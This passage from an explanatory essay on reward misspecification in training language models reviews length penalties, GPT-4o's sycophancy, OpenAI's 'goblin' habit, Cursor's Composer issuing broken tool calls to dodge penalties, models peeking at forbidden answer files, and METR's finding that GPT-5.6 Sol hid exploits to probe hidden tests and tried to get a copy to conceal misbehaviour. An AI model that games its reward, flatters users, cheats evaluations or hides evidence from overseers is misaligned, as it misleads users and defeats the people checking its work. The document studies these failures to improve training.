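The reward rose while accuracy fell by a third. Using 49 fewer tokens added 0.245 to the reward, which outweighed the loss of 18 correct answers per hundred. The run included a KL penalty, which evidently didn't prevent the drop in accuracy. On a harder set of problems, the original model averaged 97.3 tokens and 15.3% accuracy, for a reward of −0.33, which is lower than the zero a model would have received for writing nothing.

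Accuracy fell on easy problems too. On MultiArith, it dropped from 97.8% to 83.9% as answers shrank from 41.3 to 17.7 tokens. The model could already solve nearly all of these problems, so it must often have needed the working it left out. The average reward on this set also fell, from 0.77 to 0.75, so answers had become shorter than the reward justified, probably because the model had learned a general habit of writing less.

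*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a common formula that applies the penalty only to correct answers:

1 − γ × number of tokens if correct, 0 if not.

(Here γ is the size of the penalty, not the discount factor.) Under this rule, a short wrong answer earns nothing, which removes the incentive to give up. Li and colleagues similarly found that rewarding brevity only in correct answers worked better than a plain sum. A model can still gain by giving up some accuracy. If 1,000 tokens of reasoning solve a hard problem 60% of the time and 3,000 tokens solve it 80% of the time, the expected rewards with γ = 0.0001 are 0.54 and 0.56, so the longer reasoning earns more. With γ = 0.00015 they are 0.51 and 0.44, so stopping early earns more. The right penalty therefore depends on the difficulty of the problem. *Think Dense, Not Long* lists a mismatch between penalty and difficulty among the reasons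 that mixing length penalties with correctness often lowers performance.

Longer reasoning can sometimes be shortened by more with a smaller loss of accuracy. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a penalty on the whole answer cut its length by more than 56% on average and lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The paper attributes the loss to indiscriminate compression that removes essential steps. A fixed penalty on every step severely hurt performance on the harder AIME problems. The proposed method instead penalises some steps more than others. It averaged 3,486 tokens, compared with 4,676 when the penalty was spread evenly, with the same accuracy of 53.4%. Whether the 3.9-point loss is a failure depends on the true goal, since a designer who pays for the computing time might accept it.

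The results so far fit a causal failure, but an extremal one is at least as plausible. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compared several ways of controlling length on mathematics and programming tasks, and found that accuracy peaked at an intermediate length. A length penalty would then help a model that writes too much and harm one that already writes too little. The Llama model wrote only 78 tokens before the penalty, so its answers may already have been too short. To tell the two failures apart, one could sample many answers from the untrained model and grade those of about 29 tokens. If far more than 35.6% were correct on comparable problems, training did something that choosing short answers doesn't, and the failure is causal. If about the same share were correct, 29 tokens is too few, and the failure is extremal.

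In the same work, longer reasoning made the model's answers vary more between attempts, but its most common answer kept getting more accurate, even where the accuracy of single attempts levelled off or fell. A designer who takes a vote over many attempts may therefore want longer reasoning than is best for a single attempt.

Another option is to set a target instead of a fixed penalty weight. The main method in *Selective Latent Thinking* lets the model compress a few steps of written reasoning into one internal vector, with a target of compressing about 73% of the reasoning positions. The penalty weight λ rises when the compressed share is below the target and falls when it is above, so the designer needn't guess λ in advance. The final model compressed 66.8% of its positions and had a validation accuracy of 77.1%. A model trained on accuracy alone reached 77.3% but compressed only 16.9%,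 and its reasoning was roughly twice as long. The extra compression barely reduced accuracy, although the two runs also followed different training schedules.

Even here, the measure came to track its target less closely. During training, the share of positions holding three steps fell from 39.7% to 9.0%, while the share holding two rose from 34.1% to 57.8%. The average fell from about 2.1 steps per position to 1.8. The penalty counted compressed positions regardless of how many steps each held, so the model could recover accuracy by packing fewer steps into each one while losing little reward.

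### A bonus for finishing in few rounds

Agents that work in rounds, issuing commands and reading the results, can save time by using fewer rounds. Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, tested a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds while training a 4-billion-parameter model on a security task. The agent worked on practice machines, and a program checked whether it had succeeded. Success earned 1 and failure −1. Success in round h, out of a maximum of 20, earned a bonus of 1 − h/20. An alternative bonus, with a weight of 0.1, rewarded using less computing time. Both bonuses applied only to successes, so no failure could earn more than a success.

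They trained the agent for 1,000 steps on each of four rewards and tested it every 100 steps on machines with details it had not seen in training. The first two columns of figures come from the best saved version of the agent under each reward, and the last column comes from the end of training.

| Reward | Success within 5 rounds | Success within 20 rounds | Within 20 rounds, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
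| Success only | 50% | 88% | 83% |
| With round bonus | 80% | 90% | 75% |
| With time bonus | 67% | 90% | 87% |
| With both | 63% | 87% | 79% |

The round bonus on its own produced the quickest agent, with 80% success in five rounds. By the end of training, it lowered success on new machines by 8 points, both when added to the plain reward (83% to 75%) and when added to the time bonus (87% to 79%). Each figure comes from 100 test runs, so chance could easily produce one gap of this size, but it is less likely to produce two. The best saved versions differed by at most 3 points, so stopping early would have avoided most of the harm.

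Normann and colleagues suggest, only as a plausible reason for the decline, that the agent learned to guess because of the bonus. Both versions trained with the bonus often tried a familiar method in the first round, before they had any evidence that it would work on that machine. Guessing apparently did little harm on the training machines, where success stayed high under all four rewards. On unfamiliar machines, an agent has to look first and act on what it finds. Some of the decline must have another cause, since success on new machines fell under every reward.

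The round bonus favours guessing even though it never rewards failure. Suppose the agent succeeds twice on the same machine, in round 2 by a lucky guess and in round 8 after inspecting it. The plain reward is 1 both times, but with the round bonus the guess earns 1.9 and the inspection 1.6, so training strengthens the guess. The time bonus had a tenth of the weight, so if it favoured the guess by the same proportion, the difference would be 0.03 instead of 0.3. Because Normann and colleagues did not vary the weights, it is hard to conclude that time is a better measure than rounds.

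The number of rounds can also be misleading, because an agent can issue several commands in one round, which lowers the count without reducing the work. Each command reduces the time bonus separately, but the bonus also depends on how busy the servers are.

The causal label fits Normann and colleagues' explanation best. Skill makes an agent both quick and reliable, so quick agents tend to be reliable. But the bonus rewards anything that makes an agent quick, whether that is skill, guessing or skipping checks. An agent can skip checks immediately, while skill takes a long time to learn. The task reward already encourages skill by rewarding success. Among attempts that all succeed, the agent can learn only from the bonus, which rewards a quick success equally whether it came from understanding or luck.

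The usual sampling test doesn't work here because every attempt that earned the bonus succeeded by definition, so one would have to compare whole policies. If agents trained on success alone become more reliable on new machines as they become quicker, and agents trained with the speed bonus don't, the bonus has raised speed without improving skill.

A designer who wants speed only as a sign of skill can record it but leave it out of the reward. Speed then remains some evidence of skill, because training does not directly reward distorting it. If saving time is part of the true goal, it belongs in R, with a weight that reflects how many failures the designer would accept for each round saved.

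## Two extra reward signals in ChatGPT: user approval and a playful style

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT on many reward signals at once. A model first learns to imitate good replies, a stage called supervised fine-tuning, and then writes its own. OpenAI rates these for correctness, helpfulness, safety, popularity with users and adherence to the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. The choice of signals and their weights affect how the model behaves. On two occasions, a signal that OpenAI added seems to have encouraged a habit that the company then had to remove.

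### An update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and completed the release the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea "has potential". Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation, to limit the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

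OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies, along with changes to memory, fresher data and other adjustments. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies, so it probably amplified the shift.

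OpenAI called this an "early assessment", and it is a weaker claim than the common summary that thumbs-up data made ChatGPT sycophantic. Supporting that summary would require training the same model with and without the new signal and changing nothing else, and OpenAI has published no such comparison. It says that each change had looked beneficial individually, which is quite possible even if the combination was harmful. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest correction 0.2 points above an agreeing reply, and three changes each shift the balance by 0.08 points towards agreement. Any one change leaves the correction 0.12 points ahead, but all three together put the agreeing reply ahead by 0.04.

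Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) are more definite in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times, and report that the teams who examined the update concluded that the cause was too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. They do not describe an experiment either. They report that the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic, so a signal that first appeared in the April update cannot be the whole explanation.

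### Why the tests passed

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations and an A/B test. Results from the offline evaluations, which cover mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good, and the small number of users who received the new version in the A/B test appeared to like it. None of the evaluations OpenAI required before a launch tracked sycophancy, although the Model Spec discourages it.

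That second result was almost no check on the new reward, because the A/B test also measured approval. It tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. A model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with users would easily pass such a test. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many candidate versions, kept a handful based on their intelligence and safety scores, and compared those in A/B tests. The winner, known internally as HH, was the version that users preferred and returned to most often. OpenAI therefore used approval both as a reward in training and to choose among the trained models.

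The only warning came from a measure whose errors differed from the proxy's, the kind of check Garrabrant recommends. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected to its eagerness to validate users. OpenAI released the model anyway and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the A/B results look good.

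In its first explanation, the company also promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That may help, but the obvious measure, whether people come back, would have favoured HH. When OpenAI introduced the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025, some users complained that it was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend.

In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025), writing from outside OpenAI, infers that the company trained a reward model to predict the thumbs signal from single replies instead of the usual pairs, and that this model was too easy to over-optimise. He thinks ChatGPT's flattery came from a simple error in training and evaluation, not from a deliberate choice by OpenAI. Lambert also quotes a suggestion by John Schulman, one of the researchers behind the 2022 over-optimisation experiment, that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the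 prompt and rates the reply. ChatGPT's thumbs data are collected this way, so the person rating a reply about the cereal cafe has a stake in the idea that a stranger would not have.

### Approval and agreeableness

A user may approve of a reply because it helps or because it agrees with them. Agreeableness raises approval much as padding raises length. When someone only chooses among replies by approval, agreeableness acts as noise and the failure is regressional. The failure is causal when training raises agreeableness alone, for example by teaching the model to open every reply with praise.

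This division works as long as agreement does no harm. If the user is wrong, however, agreeing means repeating the error, so selection can do damage as well. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. They consider prompts that contain a false belief and compare the share p of replies that agree with it before and after training. For the best policy under a KL penalty of weight λ,

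change in p = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z,

where m₁ is the average of exp(score/λ) over the agreeing replies, m₀ is the same average over the other replies, and Z is the average over all of them. Agreement therefore increases exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀.

If the original model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, agreeing replies always score one point more than other replies, and λ is 1, training raises the share of agreeing replies to 40%. If the original model agrees only 1% of the time, the share rises to 2.7%. This kind of training therefore adds few agreeing replies when the original model seldom agrees with users' errors.

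With a strong KL penalty, only the average scores matter, but a weaker penalty gives more influence to rare, very high scores. Suppose all corrections score 0, while 90% of agreeing replies score −1 and the other 10%, which are especially charming, score 4. Agreeing replies are then worse on average, at −0.5. With a strong penalty (λ = 10), training lowers their share from 20% to 19.4%. With a weaker one (λ = 1), training raises it from 20% to 59%. A designer who checked only the averages, or tested the reward in a short training run, would conclude that it discouraged sycophancy.

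Similarly, choosing the best of N replies increases agreement if agreeing replies are over-represented near the top of the ranking. On prompts with a false belief, selection and training can both make the replies worse, so the sampling test may fail to separate regressional from causal failure. The error in the approval score is no longer independent of quality, and dependent errors can make quality fall, as shown in the section on learned rewards.

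Shapira and colleagues found that rewards favouring agreement were common in their experiments and shifted behaviour in every configuration they considered. They propose penalising agreement just enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its original level. In the first example, subtracting one point from each agreeing reply would keep their share at 20%. But the designer needs a way to recognise false beliefs in prompts, which is easier when the prompt is about arithmetic than when it is about a business plan.

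For GPT-4o itself, the label remains a plausible guess. The sampling test would need an independent judge to compare replies that users liked from the earlier model with replies from the update, and OpenAI has published no such data. Nothing in the published accounts suggests an adversarial failure.

### Rewards from what programmers do

Cursor, which makes a code editor, also turns users' reactions into rewards. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company trains its coding model, Composer, on live use and releases a new version as often as every five hours. They report two ways the model avoided bad scores.

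Composer calls tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the call was invalid, and the model began to issue broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. If success earns 1 and failure −1, an attempt with a 30% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.4, while a broken call gets 0. The model probably learned this from the penalised failures, which made genuine attempts less likely and broken calls more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

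In the second case, part of the reward depended on the model's edits, so the model received no penalty for code it did not write. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some questions are useful, but the reward never made asking another one worse than editing, and the editing rate would have dropped steeply if Cursor had not noticed and changed the formula. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" the first trick and used it deliberately. They give no evidence about what the model represented, and the incentives alone can explain both habits as causal failures.

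They argue that a model has a harder time hacking its reward when real people are using it to get work done. If the reward captures what users want, they say, raising it improves the model by definition. GPT-4o shows that raising a reward can make a model worse when the reward doesn't capture what users want. Cursor may be less prone to this failure because one of its measures is whether an edit stays in the user's code, and a friendly tone does little to make users keep an edit that breaks the program.

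### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a second incident at the company, in which its models developed a harmless habit of filling their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was overfamiliar, and the company checked for verbal tics. It found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

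With GPT-5.4, the increase was larger and mentions of "goblin" were unevenly spread across the personalities that ChatGPT offered. One personality, "Nerdy", had a system prompt that asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor. It accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so a Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions, on average, as other responses.

The prompt alone could explain some of this, since it asked for playful language. To look for a cause in training, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to examine replies that the model had written during reinforcement learning. Within each task, Codex compared how every reward signal had scored replies that mentioned a goblin or gremlin and replies that did not. Comparing within a task matters because creatures are more common in some tasks than in others. If requests for fantasy stories happened to receive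 high scores, creature words would be associated with high scores across the whole collection even if no reward favoured them.

The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave replies that mentioned creatures higher scores on average in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. That figure is a share of datasets, not of individual comparisons, and OpenAI does not report how large the differences were. The comparison also does not show that the word "goblin" itself raised the score, because a reply with a goblin in it is probably more playful in other ways too. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the reply again would separate the effect of the word from that of the playful style, much as Kim and colleagues shortened answers to isolate the effect of length.

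If the word did earn points, the failure is at least partly causal, because mentioning a creature is an easy way to sound playful without being any wittier. The failure also has an extremal side. OpenAI remarks that a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming, and each reply may have deserved its score when judged alone, but users got tired of seeing goblins repeatedly. As far as OpenAI's account indicates, the reward scored replies one at a time, so it could not take into account that the same joke had already appeared in thousands of others.

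### Where the reward never applied

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to replies written under the Nerdy prompt, but it found that during training, the rate of goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For example, with made-up figures, a rise from 4% to 8% with the prompt would come with a rise from 0.05% to 0.1% without it. The second rise is much smaller in percentage points, but it applies to 39 times as many responses.

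None of the four types describes how goblins spread to replies written without the Nerdy prompt. All four concern how a proxy relates to the goal in the situations where the designer uses the proxy, and the playful-style reward was not used under other prompts. A single network produces the replies under every prompt, and an update that makes a word more likely in one context tends to make it more likely in others. This can happen even if the model can recognise the Nerdy prompt, in which case the best policy for the combined reward would, in principle, mention goblins only there.

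In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how far such habits spread. They had a language model write answers that always included the word "goblin", and trained small models to imitate those answers under one of 15 system prompts. They did the same with three other habits and tested each model under the other prompts. The habit tended to spread further when the training prompt put the model in an internal state close to its default one. The correlation between distance from the default and how well the habit stayed confined was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

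As a remedy, they also tried adding a KL penalty for changes in the model's replies under its default prompt, while leaving its replies under the training prompt free to change. The table shows how often goblins appeared when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant".

| Model | Penalty | Under the training prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 56.0% | 39.4% |
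| Qwen3-4B | On default replies | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | On default replies | 64.0% | 6.1% |

These models learned from examples, whereas OpenAI's learned from a reward. Zhao and colleagues also tested a similar penalty in reinforcement learning, on programming problems with a grader that the model could fool. Without any penalty, the model fooled it in 49.8% of replies under the training prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that forbade doing so. With the penalty on default replies, the rate was at most 0.2% under every prompt. Accuracy under the training prompt was 44.2%, compared with 45.4% for unpenalised training and 38.0% before training. An ordinary KL penalty also stopped the cheating, but accuracy reached only 40.7%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the new penalty worked even under the training prompt because the model rarely found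 the trick, so training had few chances to reinforce it.

Designers can also benefit from this kind of spread. In another experiment, OpenAI mixed a small amount of training for beneficial traits into its usual reinforcement learning. The model then did better on dozens of evaluations of deception, reward hacking and harmful advice, even in domains the extra training had not covered.

### How the habit entered the training data

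The goblins also spread because model developers often reuse a model's own replies as examples for later training. OpenAI describes a loop that begins with the reward for a playful style. Some of the rewarded replies happen to mention a creature, and reinforcement learning makes such replies more frequent. The company then adds some of the model's replies to the data for supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate each example word for word. This reinforces the goblins as much as the useful content around them, whether or not any reward still favours them. The fine-tuned model produces more goblins, and some of its replies may become training examples in turn.

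Suppose half of the fine-tuning examples come from the previous model and the other half contain no goblins, so that imitation halves the rate of goblin mentions. Suppose also that reinforcement learning with the Nerdy reward then triples it. Starting from 1%, the rate rises to 1.5% in the next model and 2.25% in the one after. If the designer then removes the reward, the rate falls to 1.1% and then to 0.6%. In this example, the reused data keeps the habit going after the reward is removed, but the habit fades unless something keeps amplifying it.

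Reusing data may also help a habit spread from one prompt to others. When Zhao and colleagues trained a goblin habit under the default prompt and then again under other prompts, the difference between the training prompt and the rest shrank from 63.5 percentage points to 4.8. If fine-tuning on old replies put goblins into ChatGPT's default behaviour, later training for one personality could have spread them more widely than before.

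OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins dropped in GPT-5.4. It also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and a search of its fine-tuning data turned up many examples with goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI never released GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality, but the model still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction OpenAI resorted to in Codex: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they are clearly relevant.

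The reused examples make it likely that the habit outlasted its reward in GPT-5.5, but they don't prove it. OpenAI does not say whether the Nerdy reward was still part of GPT-5.5's training, and the timing leaves that open. Bogdanovici, in *how an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, notes that OpenAI also gives no absolute rates or confidence intervals, and does not estimate how much of the effect came from the prompt, the reward, the reused data, or users who had picked up the word from the model.

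Filtering worked because the habit consisted of a few words that a text search could find. The forum post *the goblins are the paperclips* notes that this also made the habit easy to detect, and predicts that most habits that leak out of their training context will be less obvious, such as a change in how often a model uses its tools or how it frames an ambiguous question. It concludes that such leaks are probably much more common than the reported cases, which is reasonable but hard to check.

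Word searches can't find sycophancy, so its origin is harder to trace. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) looked for it in three open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. They measured how often each copy abandoned a correct answer when a user pushed back, echoed a user's opinions, and validated users who asked for personal advice. After supervised fine-tuning, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

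These results are evidence against the usual view that preference training is the main source of sycophancy. They are less informative about the GPT-4o update, which used ratings by the people who had written the prompts. The goblin case also suggests another interpretation of the results. If the fine-tuning examples include replies by older chatbots, an earlier reward for agreement could have shaped those replies, and the new models would have learned sycophancy by imitating them. Yang and colleagues found that the four datasets most strongly associated with sycophancy were fine-tuning datasets in all three cases. Finding out whether a reward was ultimately responsible would require tracing who or what wrote the examples.

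## A penalty for detected cheating: when the agent has reason to act on its own scoring

Cheating is harder to detect than goblins, and a designer's detector usually catches some cases and misses others. The designer can turn this detector into a shaping term by setting F to −1 when it raises an alarm and to 0 otherwise.

A progress bonus rewards the agent for making something happen, while this penalty rewards it for not setting off the detector. The agent can avoid the penalty by no longer cheating or by cheating in a way the detector misses, and F is 0 in both cases.

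Suppose cheating always passes the task's own check, honest work passes it 60% of the time, and the penalty λ is 1. If the detector catches 80% of cheats, cheating earns 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 on average, less than the 0.6 from honest work. But if the agent finds a way to cheat that the detector catches only 10% of the time, cheating that way earns 0.9. Raising λ above 4 would make honest work the better choice again, but no value of λ deters cheating that the detector never catches.

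The circling bicycle was easy to diagnose because its return was high even though it never reached the goal. Undetected cheating shows no such mismatch, because it earns the task reward for success and the alarms stop. As in Osei's cleaning world, the penalty has to change the best policy, so it can't be potential-based. Here, though, it may not cover every way to cheat.

### A forbidden answer file

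Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tested a more refined penalty on the language model Qwen3.5-9B. The model had to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The prompt gave only a range containing the target and told the model not to open a separate file that held the exact target. A correct answer on the nth attempt earned 0.8 + 0.2/n, whether or not the model had opened the file, and a failure earned 0.

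Under ordinary reinforcement learning on this reward, the share of runs in which the model peeked rose from about 0.15 to 1.00 within ten updates, and honest solving fell to zero.

The penalty used the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. Fel and colleagues looked for a direction in the activations that separates forbidden actions from permitted ones, and scored each run by its highest reading along that direction. They standardised the scores within each group of 32 runs and subtracted up to 0.4 times the result from the reward. Suppose the full 0.4 applies, and half the runs in a group peek and score one standard deviation above the average, while the other half score one below it. A peek followed by a correct first answer then earns 0.6. An honest run earns 1.4 if its first answer is correct and 0.4 if it fails, so honest runs earn more on average than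 such a peek if they succeed more than 20% of the time.

The weight of 0.4 shrank when task rewards within a group varied less than they had at the start. If all 32 runs peek and answer correctly, the weight is zero, so the penalty has to take effect before every run is peeking.

Fel and colleagues computed the score in three ways:

- They read it from the model in training and used it only as a number to subtract from the reward, which makes high-scoring runs less likely.
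- They read it from the same model but also let training adjust the activations directly to lower the score.
- They had a separate, frozen model, Qwen3.6-35B, process the text of each run, and read the score from its activations.

All three suppressed peeking within about ten updates, and honest solving reached 0.96 to 0.98. With a penalty based on a random direction, peeking rose just as it had with no penalty, so the effect depended on what the direction measured. Another baseline discarded all peeking runs before each update, and it worked in only one of three attempts. Cursor may have had the same problem with broken tool calls, since discarding a bad example doesn't penalize the model for it.

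Peeking really did stop. Fel and colleagues counted it by whether the model opened the file, so the result doesn't depend on the detector. Training against a detector can teach a model to conceal a behaviour instead of giving it up, but the file count rules that out for peeking in this experiment. The count mattered most for the second version of the penalty, where the original detector's accuracy on a fixed set of runs fell from 0.98 to 0.57, close to chance, by update 150. In the other versions, its accuracy stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. A newly trained detector still reached at least 0.97.

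Two features of the task limit what the high scores show. The target was always the lowest number in the range, and although the prompt didn't mention this, a model that had noticed the pattern could answer at once without peeking. "Honest" solving therefore measures obedience to the prohibition more than skill at arithmetic. The designers could also see whenever the model opened the file, so they could have penalised that directly. Fel and colleagues do not list such a penalty among their baselines, so the experiment doesn't show that reading activations works better than penalising file access directly. Activations would be more useful where cheating leaves no such record.

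### From arithmetic to chess

Fel and colleagues then gave the trained models 512 chess puzzles, along with a forbidden file that contained the best move. In this experiment, none of the models had trained on chess.

| Training on the arithmetic task | Peeked | Solved honestly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 26% |
| Task reward only | 99% | 1% |
| With penalty, read from the model in training | at most 0.4% | 48–60% |
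| With penalty, read from the frozen model | at most 0.4% | 71% |

Some of the gain in honest solving comes from the absence of peeking. But even if the untrained model had honestly solved every puzzle on which it peeked, its honest total would have been 56%, which is lower than the total for the model in the last row. That model must also have solved puzzles that the untrained model failed without peeking.

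The agent evidently learned more from the penalty than to avoid one particular file. But in both tasks the answer was in a plainly forbidden file, so the result is little evidence about other forms of cheating, such as exploiting a bug in a grading program.

The evidence is also limited for longer training and stronger models. Fel and colleagues report that long training can make the original detector less reliable even when the scoring model is frozen, and they leave the length of training and the behaviour of the largest models as open questions. A stronger model might find ways to cheat that a weaker one can't, much as larger traffic controllers learned to block the ramp.

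In their experiments on harmful answers, the reward consisted only of the internal score and a KL term. Training on it sharply reduced harmful answers, but with longer training the answers became long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored low on harmfulness but were useless. This happened because the model, like the boat, had an F and no R, not because it evaded the detector.

### Does tampering require a model of the scorer?

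The peeking model broke a rule but did not interfere with the scoring program. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses "reward tampering" for cases where the agent inappropriately influences the process that produces its reward, for example by changing the reward function, the feedback that trains that function, or the information that function receives. The term excludes gaming a badly chosen reward.

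Their version of Rocks & Diamonds shows the incentive. Two tiles control whether each rock and each diamond in the goal area counts as +1 or −1. The reward initially favours rocks by mistake, and visiting the user corrects it. If the grid holds one diamond and two rocks, an agent that accepts the correction can earn at most 1 per step, by delivering only the diamond. An agent that avoids the user and steps on the diamond tile makes all three objects count as +1 and can earn up to 3 per step.

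Whether a failure like this is adversarial, and not merely causal, depends on how much the definition of "adversarial" requires of the agent. Manheim and Garrabrant's description supports a stricter definition, because their agent has its own goal and acts "knowing" that the regulator will select on the metric.

Requiring this knowledge makes practical sense. If an agent has only learned that a certain action raises its reward, the designer can block that action, and the agent has to find another by trial and error. An agent that represents the scorer can search deliberately for another way to raise its reward, and it can behave well wherever it expects a check.

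The opposing view is that ordinary optimisation is enough to produce tampering. Everitt and colleagues define an agent as having an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises the reward it observes, with no condition on the agent's beliefs. They allow that some tampering may take advanced causal reasoning, but add that "competence often precedes comprehension". They also point out that a movement in a grid counts as tampering only because the designer treats certain tiles as the reward function, so tampering in that sense requires no particular thought from the agent.

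Experiments support this view, at least with regard to behaviour. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world in which the agent's feedback is stored in physical objects. In one design, the reward is the distance between two blocks along an axis, so an agent that is supposed to collect apples can raise its reward by pushing a block instead. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), agents trained in this world with standard algorithms learned to tamper with their feedback.

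Ordinary optimisation can produce tampering, but that doesn't make all tampering adversarial. Under the narrow reading used here, pushing the blocks is metric manipulation, like turning the brick over, and the failure is causal.

Testing for tampering on a new task can't reliably separate the two kinds of agent, because an agent without a model of the scorer may also tamper where training never rewarded it. The model trained on the arithmetic reward alone opened the forbidden file in 99% of chess puzzles, and a general habit of opening such files would be enough to explain this.

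### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

Uesato and colleagues also propose a remedy that does not depend on detecting tampering. They warn that feedback that punishes tampering may fail if the agent discovers a form the evaluator misses. In their method, the agent instead draws two actions independently from its policy at each step. It carries out the first and asks the supervisor to rate the second, and training uses only that rating.

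Suppose the supervisor rates work at 1 and pushing the block at 0, and a push adds 5 to whatever rating the agent receives. A standard agent gets 1 for working and 5 for pushing, so it learns to push. If the agent with separate feedback pushes the block with probability p, it receives an average rating of 1 + 5p when it asks about work and 5p when it asks about pushing. The average for work is higher by 1 for every value of p, so training favours work even if the agent always pushes the block.

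In their experiments, agents trained this way avoided tampering and still did the task well. The proof assumes that tampering changes every rating by the same amount, whichever action the agent asks about. Many realistic forms of tampering violate this assumption. For example, a program that interferes with its own tests raises only its own score. The method also requires a supervisor who can judge an action's long-term consequences in advance. Uesato and colleagues regard it as a complement to explicit penalties, not a replacement.

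### GPT-5.6 Sol and the hidden tests

Gao and colleagues judged their 2022 models too weak for adversarial failure. They allowed that this might change, and warned that their fitted curves could then break down. Their judgement no longer holds as a general claim about language models.

The evidence comes from a 26 June post by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon, the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In some runs, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite.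 In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

The estimated time horizon depended heavily on what METR did with these runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The way an evaluator counts cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. If a model solves three of ten long tasks honestly, cheats on four and fails three, its success rate is 30% when cheating counts as failure, 70% when it counts as success, and 50% when the evaluator discards the four tasks. METR does not consider any of its three estimates a robust measure of the model's capabilities.

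This behaviour may meet the narrow definition of adversarial failure. Looking for hidden tests makes sense for an agent that represents those tests as deciding its result, and METR, which had access to the model's raw written reasoning, observed substantial reasoning about the evaluation environment. OpenAI also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Concealment presupposes someone who might look, so these incidents are harder to explain as a causal failure than the case of the robot arm, which upturned its brick but did not try to hide anything.

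A better test would still be to change only what the model can learn about the scoring. METR says that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can influence the rate of cheating, but wording may also change what the model treats as allowed. The evidence also comes from an evaluation, when the model was not training on METR's score, so it cannot show which reward, if any, produced the habit. But it makes "adversarial" a serious explanation for a current model's behaviour, which it was not for GPT-4o's flattery or the goblins.

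OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but that readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

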